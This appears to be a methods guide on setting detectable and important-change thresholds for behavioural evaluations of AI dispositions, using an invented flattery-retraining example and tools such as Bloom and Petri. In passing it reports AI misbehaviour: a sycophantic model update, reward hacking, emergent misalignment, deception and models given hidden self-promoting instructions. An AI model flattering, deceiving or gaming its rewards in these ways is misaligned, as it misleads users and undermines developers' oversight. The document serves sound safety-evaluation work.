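# Setting Meaningful Effect Thresholds for Behavioural Evaluations of AI Dispositions

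## Two questions to ask about a change in an AI system's behaviour

A behavioural evaluation tests how an AI model tends to act, such as whether it flatters its users, deceives them or resists shutdown. Developers run these tests before they release a model and compare the scores with those of earlier models. Any such comparison raises two questions. Is the difference between the scores larger than the measurement error? And is it large enough to matter? Medical researchers have worked on both questions since the 1980s, mostly for questionnaires about pain, breathlessness and mood, and they have a threshold for each. The *minimal detectable change* (MDC) is the smallest difference that measurement error alone would rarely produce. The *minimal important difference* (MID) is the smallest difference that matters to the people concerned or would change a decision.

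Suppose a developer finds that its chat model flatters people too much, and retrains it. Before and after the retraining, the developer runs the model once on each of the same 100 test situations, and a second language model scores every conversation for flattery from 1 (none) to 10 (extreme). The average score falls from 3.2 to 2.8. Did the model's behaviour change, and is a drop of 0.4 large enough to matter?

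### How such a score comes about

The *target model* is the model being tested. A *scenario* is a test situation, such as a user showing the model a business plan with an obvious flaw and asking for its opinion. A *rollout* is one run of the target model through one scenario, which produces a transcript. The *judge* is a language model that grades the transcript using a *rubric*, written instructions on what earns a 2 and what earns an 8. The *suite score* is the average of the judge's scores over all scenarios, which here went from 3.2 to 2.8.

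The invented set-up is close to real practice. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool in which one model writes scenarios from a researcher's description of a behaviour, another plays the user (and any software tools) in conversation with the target, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The paper compares 16 models on four behaviours, including "delusional sycophancy", which is related to flattery. It uses three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour, because the tool writes new scenarios each time and the results differ somewhat from run to run.

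Developers draw public conclusions from scores like these. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Petri, a related tool that tests a wider range of behaviours, had been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of three earlier models.

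These tests aim to measure a *disposition*, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, as distinct from what the model is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such tendencies propensities and notes that, while more capability never reduces success on a task, too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, a model with very low risk aversion is reckless, and one with very high risk aversion is paralysed. Too little flattery is probably harmful as well, because a developer who trains too hard against praise can produce a model that finds fault with good work, so a falling flattery score is not always an improvement.

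*EigenBench* (2025) offers some evidence that models have stable dispositions, although prompts can easily outweigh them. The study combined five language models with five prompted personas and compared the 25 combinations on a measure of value alignment. The persona explained 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model explained 21%. A developer who changes the prompts between two measurements therefore cannot use them as a before-and-after comparison of the model.

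### Four statistical terms

Suppose that the 100 flattery scores before retraining have a *standard deviation* of 2.0, which means that individual scores typically lie about 2 points from their average. A rollout that scores 1 or 5 is therefore not unusual.

The *standard error* is how far the average would typically be from its long-run value if the developer drew another 100 scenarios of the same kind. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, which here is 2.0 divided by 10, or 0.2.

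A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, here from about 2.8 to 3.6. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run average.

*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 80% power for a drop of 0.4 would miss a real drop of that size one time in five.

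The new average of 2.8 is almost exactly at the edge of the old interval, which doesn't settle whether the change is more than chance. The new average has its own error, which makes the comparison less certain. But the model faced the same 100 scenarios both times, so the error from the choice of scenarios partly cancels out. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the spread comes from the scenarios, the rollouts and the judge.

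### Where the two thresholds come from

By the late 1980s many clinical trials used quality-of-life questionnaires as a main outcome, but it was hard to explain to doctors what a half-point difference meant. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989), in *Measurement of health status: Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference*, defined an important difference as the smallest one that patients perceive as beneficial and that is also large enough to require a change in treatment, if side effects and cost are no obstacle. They compared the scores of patients with chronic heart and lung disease with the patients' own ratings of how much they had changed overall, and found that an important difference was about 0.5 points per question on a seven-point scale.

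The other threshold comes from psychotherapy research. In *Clinical Significance*, Jacobson and Truax (1991) objected that a statistical test shows whether an effect is real but not whether it is useful to the client. They thought the usual solution, the standardised effect size, had the same problem because it divides the average change by the spread among people. If everyone on an obesity treatment loses about two pounds and the untreated group loses nothing, the effect size can be very large even though the weight loss is trivial.

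Their own proposal had two parts. The *reliable change index* divides one client's change by the error expected in a difference between two scores, and a value above 1.96 is unlikely unless the client really changed. They also checked whether the client ended up within the range of people without the problem. The two parts can give very different results. When Jacobson and colleagues re-examined published trials of marital therapy, the therapies had beaten the control groups, yet fewer than half of the treated couples finished in the happily married range.

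Over the next fifteen years, researchers blurred the distinction again. Asking patients what matters is slow, so several groups looked for a shortcut in the statistics of the scores. One proposal set the important change at half a standard deviation, and another at one *standard error of measurement* (SEM), the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless repetition would give. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) argued that these shortcuts answered the wrong question. Supporters of half a standard deviation had themselves explained it by the limits of people's ability to tell differences apart, which makes it a threshold of detection. The shortcuts also matched patients' judgements only some of the time. When researchers counted "a little better" as important, the important change was close to one SEM; when they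 required something like "a good deal better", it was about two and a half. Measurement error cannot be used to decide which of those wordings is right.

So de Vet and colleagues kept two benchmarks on the same scale, the detectable change and the important change. The detectable change is calculated from the SEM with a short formula. The important change needs an *anchor*, an outside criterion with a clear meaning, such as the patient's own rating. With both benchmarks, a researcher can check whether a questionnaire is precise enough to detect the smallest change that matters. *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference* (Turner, Schünemann and colleagues, 2010) then compared five statistical shortcuts with patient- or doctor-anchored values on four medical instruments. The shortcut that came closest differed between instruments, and Turner and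 colleagues would accept such figures only as stopgaps.

Researchers have never agreed on what to call these thresholds. Flood, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, counted 39 different terms for them in 318 studies. Anyone who uses a published "minimal" difference has to look up how it was derived.

### Detectable, important, both or neither

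A change can pass either threshold without the other, which gives four cases.

*Detectable and important.* To test their tool, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions that produced odd habits, then compared them with the same models without the instructions. The scores clearly separated the two versions for nine out of ten habits. One habit was forming emotional bonds with users in vulnerable situations, which a developer would have good reason to correct before release.

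*Detectable but unimportant.* Suppose the invented developer had used 40,000 scenarios and flattery had fallen from 3.20 to 3.15. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error of each average is 0.01, so the drop is well beyond chance, but a user would be very unlikely to notice it. Zhou, Bisson and Zhao (2021) warn of the same problem in clinical trials in *A Statistical Inference Framework for the Minimal Clinically Important Difference*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, notes that with enough repeated runs any non-zero difference becomes "significant". It advises reporting the effect size and its confidence interval first and the test result last.

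*Important but not detected.* In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was markedly sycophantic, a change important enough that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI reported afterwards that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Expert testers had worried about the model's tone and style but had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The change was missed mainly because no evaluation was aimed at sycophancy, but a test aimed at the right behaviour can also miss an important change if its results are too noisy.

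*Neither.* The developer runs the old model through the scenarios again, with nothing changed, and gets 3.1 where it had 3.2. This case is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for the previous one. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts shift when their instructions are reworded, specified before most of its data was collected that differences under 0.02 on its consistency score had no practical meaning. Some of its estimates fell within that limit. But on the relevance task, 13 of 24 comparisons were too small to detect an effect of the size they reported, and *JudgeSense* rightly does not treat a small estimate from such a comparison as evidence of a small effect.

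### What more data can and cannot buy

The smallest change an evaluation can detect depends on the amount of data. Going from 100 scenarios to 400 would cut the invented developer's standard error from 0.2 to 0.1, and 10,000 scenarios would cut it to 0.02. A smaller standard error doesn't show whether users are better off with a model that scores 2.8. In *Minimal important differences in the social sciences, part 1*, Hanretty (2024) compares a drug that takes off fourteen kilograms, give or take four kilograms, with one that takes off fourteen grams, give or take four grams. Only the first effect is impressive, although the two estimates are equally precise for their size.

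A change can be important even if current measurements are too imprecise to detect it. Estimates of deaths in the Iraq conflict, for example, run from 26,000 to 1.0 million. If that gap were ordinary measurement error, a difference of several thousand deaths would be undetectable, but no one would conclude that it was unimportant. The sensible response is to measure better. Hanretty finds it reasonable to treat the smallest detectable change as a floor for the smallest important one when a measure is unlikely to improve soon, as with indices of democracy, because a better measurement might show that a smaller difference went the other way. That reasoning mostly doesn't apply to AI evaluations, because running another thousand rollouts is usually a matter of money.

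Adding test items usually helps, but the judge sets a limit. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that judges had given to AI systems and found that a particular judge may consistently rate a particular system too high or too low. Extra test items don't reduce this error; only adding judges does. On a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest detectable differences between systems ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28. The hypothetical drop of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 would be about 0.22 on Anand's scale, too small to detect even at the lower end of that range. This comparison is rough and perhaps too pessimistic, because Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge, and a judge may well treat two versions of one model more similarly than two unrelated systems.

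### Where the patient analogy stops

To learn how much a questionnaire's scores vary when a patient's health hasn't changed, medical researchers need people whose health is stable between two visits, and they can never be quite sure they have found them. A *checkpoint*, one trained model with fixed weights, does stay the same, so the developer can run it through a scenario ten times, with no memory of the earlier runs, and see how much the scores vary.

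*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the reliable change index to language models, though to measure ability rather than dispositions. The study put 2,000 exam questions to successive versions of two small models, ten times each, and treated each question as the index would normally treat a patient. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher overall than Llama 3. Among the questions that remained after Cacioli excluded those both versions always got right or always got wrong, 34% had reliably improved and 28% had reliably deteriorated. An average can therefore hide many changes in both directions, and the same could happen with a flattery score. Cacioli notes that only the index's core logic carries over to language models, which is that a change counts if it is larger than imprecision alone could produce.

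Some of the formulas apply less well to AI systems. De Vet and colleagues allow researchers to estimate the SEM from a single sitting, using a coefficient that measures how well a questionnaire's items agree with one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applied a coefficient of this family to a judge's yes-or-no verdicts and got 0.5223. Verdicts with no scoring error gave 0.5231, so the coefficient reflected the set of responses and almost nothing about the judge. Since models are easy to rerun, measuring the variation directly is safer.

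A developer can repeat the same *training recipe* (the method and its data) with a new random seed and get a somewhat different checkpoint, which may flatter a little more or less. Results from one retrained checkpoint can therefore support the claim that this model changed, but not the claim that the recipe reduces flattery.

The larger gap concerns importance. Jaeschke and colleagues could ask patients whether a change they had experienced was worth having, but a model has no experience of its own improvement to report. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *Unravelling the mystery of the 'minimum important difference'* describes a later definition that also lets informed proxies, such as clinicians, judge what is important, though a proxy may be unable to rate something only the patient can feel, such as breathlessness. With flattery, a developer can ask the users affected, but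 people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI found that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and thought that this had probably amplified the shift in GPT-4o. The two parts of the 1989 definition, a benefit that people perceive and a reason to act differently, can therefore conflict, and the developer has to decide which one its threshold should follow.

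## Choosing what to score and what to compare

A threshold applies only to the measure it was calculated for. If 0.5 points is the smallest detectable change in an average score over 100 flattery scenarios, that threshold doesn't apply to the share of conversations with severe flattery, or to an average over a different mix of scenarios. A developer therefore has to settle on the claim and the measure before calculating either threshold.

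### One model, one recipe or one scenario

When the hypothetical developer reports that flattery fell from 3.2 to 2.8, the claim could be about the retrained model, the training method or particular conversations. Each of these claims needs a different kind of repetition to support it.

The most modest claim is that the retrained checkpoint flatters less than the old one. That claim is enough for a developer choosing between two finished models. The developer can test it by running both models on the same large set of scenarios, without any further training runs.

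A claim about the training recipe needs several training runs, because each resulting checkpoint counts as only one observation of the recipe, even if it is tested on ten thousand scenarios. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows how much results can vary between runs. The study took models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave and trained them further with methods that reward agreement among a model's own answers. One method, which generates three candidate answers in different ways and trains on the best, cut reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 27.7 percentage points on average. But the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and 7 of the 27 runs showed no reduction, so a developer who trained only once could easily have seen no benefit. The runs covered several base models as well as several seeds, so the spread would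 probably be smaller for a single base model.

Recipe claims also need a suitable comparison, because almost any fine-tuning can shift behaviour. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences. Their judge classed 5.88% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned, similar to the rates others had reported after training on harmful data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained control models on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The invented developer could likewise retrain the old model on the same prompts with ordinary, unedited answers. If flattery falls just as much, editing flattery out of the answers did not cause the drop.

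Domingues and colleagues trained only one checkpoint for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset. As they point out, their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so their results are best read as claims about those 104 checkpoints.

Claims about a single scenario, such as "the model now points out the flaw in the business plan", need repeated rollouts of that scenario by both models, and rollouts of the other 99 scenarios can't replace them. The developer in the invented example has only one rollout per scenario from each model, so a fall from 7 to 3 in one scenario may be due to chance. Cacioli's study of exam questions ran every question ten times, which is the right design for this kind of claim.

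A developer who runs repeated rollouts also has to decide how to combine their scores. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a guide to the Petri tool, offers the mean, the median and the maximum, among others. Unlike the mean and median, the maximum measures how bad the behaviour can get, and it grows with the number of rollouts. If a model flatters severely in 10% of rollouts, the chance of at least one severe case is 41% in five rollouts and 65% in ten. Maxima are therefore comparable only between models with the same number of rollouts.

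### How Bloom and Petri differ

Gupta and colleagues designed Bloom to measure one behaviour at a time, in four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, and any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
2. Ideation: it writes the scenarios, each with a setting, a simulated user and instructions for the target model.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user until the conversation reaches its maximum length or the target shows the behaviour.
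4. Judgment: the judge scores every transcript, and a further model writes a report on the whole suite.

Bloom's main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more, though it can also report the average score. The limit on conversation length has to be the same for both models, because a higher limit gives the simulated user more chances to bring out the behaviour.

Petri is a tool for exploration, in which an auditor model receives a paragraph of instructions, invents a user and improvises. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else when the target resists, and the judge scores the result on up to 38 built-in dimensions. The judge also reads the branches the auditor abandoned, as Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains. A Petri score therefore reflects what a persistent auditor can get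 out of a model more than how the model behaves in a typical conversation. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and combined it with Bloom. For measuring a single behaviour, Meridian Labs now recommends the rebuilt Bloom, where rollback is off by default.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran every target model through 181 scenarios, and three judges scored each model's 362 transcripts. Anthropic cautioned that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios give a model a chance to show the behaviour being scored, a number it described as "largely arbitrary".

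Differences between models also depend on that mix. Suppose the invented developer adds 100 scenarios in which users ask for unit conversions and neither model flatters the user, so every score is 1. The two averages become 2.1 and 1.9, and the drop shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 although neither model has changed. A threshold in points therefore applies only to the set of scenarios it was chosen for.

The original Bloom could repeat exact prompts only in single-turn tests. The rebuilt version, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, saves its scenarios as text files that a developer can edit once and reuse. The conversations can still differ, because the simulated user reacts to what the target says.

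### Average or rate

The average score and the elicitation rate can lead to different conclusions about the same transcripts. The table shows invented scores for ten scenarios before retraining and after two different retraining attempts.

| Invented model | Scores in ten scenarios | Average | Share scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 | 3.2 | 10% |
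| Attempt A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 7 | 2.8 | 10% |
| Attempt B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7 | 3.2 | 30% |

Attempt A made mild flattery slightly milder but didn't affect the one severe case, so the average fell and the rate of severe flattery did not change. Attempt B slightly improved five conversations and made two much worse, which left the average unchanged but made severe flattery three times as common.

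The rate is the better measure if the worry is that a model will occasionally tell someone in a crisis that their delusions are true, and the average is better if the worry is frequent, mild, unearned praise. The average treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 8 to 9, which few people would defend for a trait like deception. The rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so with a threshold of 7, a fall from 7 to 6 registers but a fall from 6 to 1 doesn't. Developers can report both, but should name the main one beforehand.

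A single rate for "misalignment" in general can also hide which behaviours changed, so a developer who cares about flattery should score it directly. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on a widely used set of eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 (where 1 is the largest possible shift) on at least one specific behaviour, most often deception.

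### Where the cut-off lies

Every rate needs a cut-off, and the best evidence on how much its position matters comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Most studies have a judge score each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without the coherence cut-off, which excludes gibberish, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent, because a judge doesn't treat incoherent text as a refusal to endorse harm.

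Domingues and colleagues applied the same two cutoffs to eight behaviours, then recalculated their results for fifteen combinations, with coherence cutoffs from 30 to 70 and behaviour cutoffs from 10 to 50. The ranking of their eight models hardly changed. The average rank correlation with the ranking under the standard cutoffs was 0.984, and at worst two adjacent models swapped places. The size of each model's overall shift typically varied by 3% to 12%, excluding one model that had barely shifted.

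That result supports ranking models as different as these, whose overall shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. But the models that swapped places had similar scores, so a developer comparing two versions of one model can rely on it less.

The choice of cutoff can affect the size of a measured change much more than its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* recalculated the results of 75 training runs with different alignment cutoffs. Misalignment fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a cutoff of 20, 4.3 points with 30 and 6.7 points with 40. At each cutoff, it fell in at least 96% of the runs. The paper attributes the difference in size to training mostly removing borderline replies and leaving the worst ones largely in place. A developer who treated 5 points as the smallest important fall would pass the training method with a cutoff of 40 but fail it with 20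 or 30.

Even how a score exactly at the threshold is treated matters. In one set of replies that Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored, 26.87% were misaligned if a score of exactly 30 didn't count and 42.00% if it did. About 15% of the replies must have scored exactly 30, presumably because judges tend to give round numbers. When the researchers instead averaged all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, the rate was 32.71% under either rule. Domingues and colleagues score this way too, which probably helps to explain their stable results. But the method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and several recent OpenAI models either don't return them or return too few.

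Bloom's whole-number scores have the same weakness. In the table above, changing "7 or more" to "more than 7" would reduce all three rates to zero. The rebuilt Bloom's rubric also describes scores in bands (1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10), so keeping the old cut-off of 7 would split the 5–7 band. A cut-off of 8 would at least match a boundary between bands.

An evaluation also needs a rule for which replies to include in the denominator. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) removes off-task replies such as computer code, then replies with a coherence score of 50 or less, then replies without a numerical alignment score, which include refusals. It then counts the alignment scores below 30 among the remaining replies. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* keeps refusals and counts them as aligned. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are misaligned and 40 are refusals. The misalignment rate is 10% with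 refusals included and 17% without them. If retraining then raises the number of refusals to 60 and leaves the 10 misaligned replies unchanged, the rate without refusals rises to 25%, and the developer seems to have made the model worse.

Domingues and colleagues decide whether to count refusals based on the behaviour they are measuring. When they test whether a model gives dangerous instructions, a refusal is a good answer, so they keep it in the denominator. They exclude refusals from tests of lying because a refusal gives no evidence about whether the model would have lied.

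### Room to rise and room to fall

A rise from 0% to 12% and a rise from 70% to 82% are equal in percentage points, but the model that started at 70% has used up 40% of the room it had left. Domingues and colleagues correct for this by dividing each change by the *headroom*, the distance between the starting rate and 100%:

corrected change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the behaviour now occurs every time. Deception rose by about 24 points in Llama 3.3 70B, which started at 46%, and by about 12 points in Gemma 4 31B, which started at 70%. After the correction, the two shifts are almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.43. The correction makes practically no difference for behaviours that start near zero.

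The formula suits research on training that makes models worse, but it can mislead a developer who is trying to improve one. A fall from 5% to 1% removes four fifths of a behaviour but gives a corrected change of only −0.04. A fall from 70% to 66% removes about a seventeenth of the behaviour but gives a corrected change of −0.13. Dividing by the starting rate makes more sense for improvements, and gives −0.80 and −0.06. That ratio is very unstable when the starting rate is low, so the developer should always report the starting and final rates next to it.

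Most of the traits that safety researchers worry about start low. Before fine-tuning, none of the eight models in the benchmark made anti-human statements in more than 0.6% of its scored replies, and none produced abusive content in more than 5.4%. Anthropic found in January 2026 that the best models then available rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Low starting rates create a *floor effect*, in which the test can show that a model has got worse but has little room to show an improvement. If a model misbehaves in 1% of rollouts, a suite of 100 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no misbehaviour, and halving the rate would be almost impossible to detect. The invented flattery score has more room to fall. Its average of 3.2 is 2.2 points above the minimum, and the drop of 0.4 covers 18% of that distance.

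Low scores can also come from scenarios that give the model little chance to show the behaviour. When Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios to make them more realistic, several models scored lower for drastic action taken on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably overlooked the temptations, which now came later and among more mundane material.

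Harder scenarios are the obvious remedy for a floor effect, as long as evaluators test both models on them and don't treat the resulting rate as the rate in ordinary use. Another option is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a prepared good answer and a prepared bad one, which the software of Domingues and colleagues also supports. These probabilities can shift even if the model never writes the bad answer, but they are a less direct measure of what a user would see.

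*Ceiling effects* are the same problem at the top of the scale. Bloom couldn't distinguish a model with hidden instructions to promote itself from the unaltered model, because the unaltered model already promoted itself at a similarly high rate.

### What to write down in advance

With saved transcripts, a developer can try ten cut-offs in a minute and report the one with the largest drop. The best protection is to write the choices down before the retrained model's first run. The checklist of Gupta, Nutter and colleagues includes the cut-offs, the treatment of boundary values, the way scores are combined and the judge's version, prompt and settings. It also asks researchers to report the base rate and to match the claim to the evidence. The invented developer's plan might contain these points:

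- The claim is about the retrained checkpoint and its predecessor. It doesn't extend to the recipe, because there was only one training run.
- Both models go through the same 100 saved scenarios once, with the same simulated-user model, length limit, judge and rubric. If the rubric needs a correction, the judge rescores both sides.
- The main measure is the average score. The share of rollouts scoring 7 or more, with 7 included, comes second.
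- Refusals stay in. Incoherent replies drop out, and the developer reports how many there were for each model.
- Meridian Labs recommends checking the quality of the test conversations before looking at any other score. If the simulated user fails to set up a scenario properly, the developer reruns it for both models.
- The developer also calculates the rate with cut-offs of 6 and 8, and publishes those figures whatever they turn out to be.

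## Measuring how much scores vary when nothing has changed

To judge whether the 0.4 fall in its average flattery score is meaningful, the hypothetical developer needs to know how much that average usually varies between measurements. It can estimate this with a noise study, which repeats the measurement and changes only things that shouldn't matter.

The results are easiest to work with as variances. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, and variances from independent sources simply add up. The part that comes from one source is a *variance component*. The invented example has five:

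| Source | What varies | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Some scenarios draw more flattery than others from both models | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Scenario-by-model | Some scenarios draw unusually much or little flattery from one model only | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Rollout | The same model responds differently each time it runs through a scenario | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Regrading | The judge gives the same transcript different scores | 0.25 | 0.5 |
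| Training seed | The same recipe produces checkpoints that flatter slightly more or less overall | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The training seed can't vary within one checkpoint, so the spread comes from the other four variance components, which add up to 3.86. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.96, which matches the spread of about 2.0 that the developer saw in its 100 scores.

### How to run a noise study

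A full noise study has five parts:

1. Regrade: the judge scores 50 saved transcripts five times each, and nothing else changes.
2. Rerun: each model goes through 50 of the scenarios five times, and the judge scores every new transcript once.
3. Reword: a person or a model paraphrases the scenarios and the rubric without changing their meaning, and the developer tests both models again.
4. Swap: other judges score the same transcripts. A different model can also play the simulated user.
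5. Retrain: the developer repeats the training recipe with new random seeds and tests every resulting checkpoint.

Subtraction separates the components of the variance. In the invented example, when the judge repeatedly grades a single transcript, the scores have a variance of 0.25. When the model reruns a scenario, the scores have a variance of 1.25. Because the judge grades each new transcript, 0.25 of this is regrading noise, and the remaining 1.00 comes from differences between rollouts.

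To separate the two scenario components, the developer averages each model's five rollouts of each scenario and calculates the covariance between the two models' averages. Covariance measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Here it is 2.25, which is the scenario component, because only something that affects both models can make their averages move together. The old model's 50 averages have a variance of 2.86. Of this, 2.25 is the scenario component and 0.25 is noise, which is a fifth of the rollout variance of 1.25 because each average covers five rollouts. The remaining 0.36 is the scenario-by-model component.

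The scenario-by-model component reflects real differences between the models, so it isn't error in the usual sense. For example, retraining might eliminate flattery about business plans but not about poems. The measured drop would then depend on how many scenarios of each kind the suite contains.

### Grading the same transcript again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models repeat every judgement 50 times on 29 tasks. When a judge scored a single answer from 1 to 10, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, slightly more than the invented judge's 0.5. When it had to pick the better of two answers, it went against its usual choice 13.6% of the time. Most of these reversals came from a minority of tasks. The median task had a reversal rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of tasks had a rate above 20%.

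Regrading noise made up 44.7% of the variance in Yagubyan's scores. That share is high partly because nearly all the answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so there were few real differences between them. The same amount of noise would make up only about 9% of the variance in the invented flattery suite, where scenarios differ widely. A developer borrowing a figure from another study should therefore use the variance in points, not the percentage, and only if the judge and scale are similar.

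One way to reduce this variation is to set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. In Yagubyan's study, this cut the rate of reversals from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining variation comes from how the provider's servers process requests.

Regrading noise also depends heavily on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 Bloom transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for transcripts with high average scores. A consistent judge needs to grade each transcript only once, but it may make the same mistake every time.

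### Running the same scenario again

Models usually write with some randomness, so two rollouts of the same scenario can go quite differently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reran models on requests they might refuse, changing only the random seed. Depending on the model, 12% to 24% of requests got a refusal in some runs and an answer in others at a temperature of 1, and 5% to 12% still did at a temperature of zero. Setting the target model's temperature to zero is a poor remedy anyway if users will run it at a higher temperature.

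Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with very low or very high average scores gave similar results each time, while those with middling averages varied most, because small differences in the conversation could raise or lower the score. The researchers found the same pattern when they wrote five variations of each of ten scenarios.

The limits of the scale explain part of this. If a scenario's scores average 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, most of them must be 1 or 2, and their standard deviation can't exceed about 2.1. With an average of 5.5, it can be as high as 4.5.

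The rollout variance of 1.00 in the invented example is therefore an average over scenarios whose scores vary little and scenarios whose scores vary a lot. The developer should pick the scenarios for its noise study at random from the suite, because choosing the most interesting ones would probably overstate the noise. It should also rerun both models, because retraining that moves many scenarios' scores from the middle of the scale to the bottom makes the new model's scores less noisy than the old model's.

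### Other wordings and other judges

Changing the order or wording of questions can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave 25 open-source models standard personality questionnaires, in which a model rates from 1 to 5 how well statements describe it. They put the questions in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Most of the experiments used a temperature of zero, so the variation came mainly from order and wording.

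Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3, which would be about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. In the four models with more than 50 billion parameters that took this test, paraphrasing significantly increased the variation beyond what reordering had caused. Letting models reason before they answered mostly made their answers more variable.

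These are self-descriptions, which may vary more or less than a model's behaviour does. The figures are also for individual questions, and an average over many questions would vary less. But the study shows that answers to one wording in one order are weak evidence of a model's traits.

Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its answer. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning for ten of the tasks, and the judge's majority choice changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks.

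The choice of model to simulate the user can also affect the result. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in conversations with a model that had hidden instructions to become more and more peppy. When GPT-5 played the user, the instructed model scored only about 1 point higher than an unaltered one, compared with about 6 points higher when the other three did.

For a before-and-after comparison, the developer should test both models under each wording and with each judge, then see how much the *difference* between the models varies. If a new rubric raises both averages by half a point, the comparison is unaffected. But if the drop is 0.4 with one rubric and 0.1 with another, the result depends on the rubric, and adding more scenarios won't fix that.

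### Generalizability theory

Changing one condition at a time doesn't show how conditions combine. One judge may be strict about flattery in medical conversations but lenient about flattery of poems, and the developer would discover this only by having several judges score several kinds of scenario. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with this by crossing the conditions, so that every judge scores every item under every wording. A statistical model then splits the total variance into a component for each source and for each combination of sources, called an *interaction* (scenario-by-model, for example).

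This first step is the *generalizability study*. In the *decision study* that follows, the researcher uses the components to calculate how precise other designs would be, without collecting new data. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the method to language models. For a single judge, and leaving out temperature, the formula is:

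variance of the average = item / N + wording / V + item-by-wording / (N × V) + residual / (N × V × R)

N is the number of items, V the number of wordings of the judge's instructions, and R the number of times the judge repeats each score. The residual is the variation that remains when all the conditions are the same. Doubling the number of items halves the item component but doesn't change the wording component, which stays at its full size if the study uses only one wording.

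Adding items can make a study more misleading. Messing simulated studies in which wording, judge and temperature all had effects of similar size, and calculated the usual 95% confidence interval from the spread of the item scores alone. The interval contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items, but only 5% of the time with 2,000. The extra items made the interval much narrower, but the particular wording, judge and temperature used in each study still shifted its centre away from the true average.

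A before-and-after comparison avoids part of this problem. If a wording makes the judge harsher on every transcript, it moves both averages equally, so its effect cancels out of the difference. Messing therefore drops the wording component when comparing models, but keeps it when checking a score against a fixed limit, such as "average flattery below 3". The errors Anand found, where a judge favours one particular system, don't cancel out.

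### Where the variance came from in a safety benchmark

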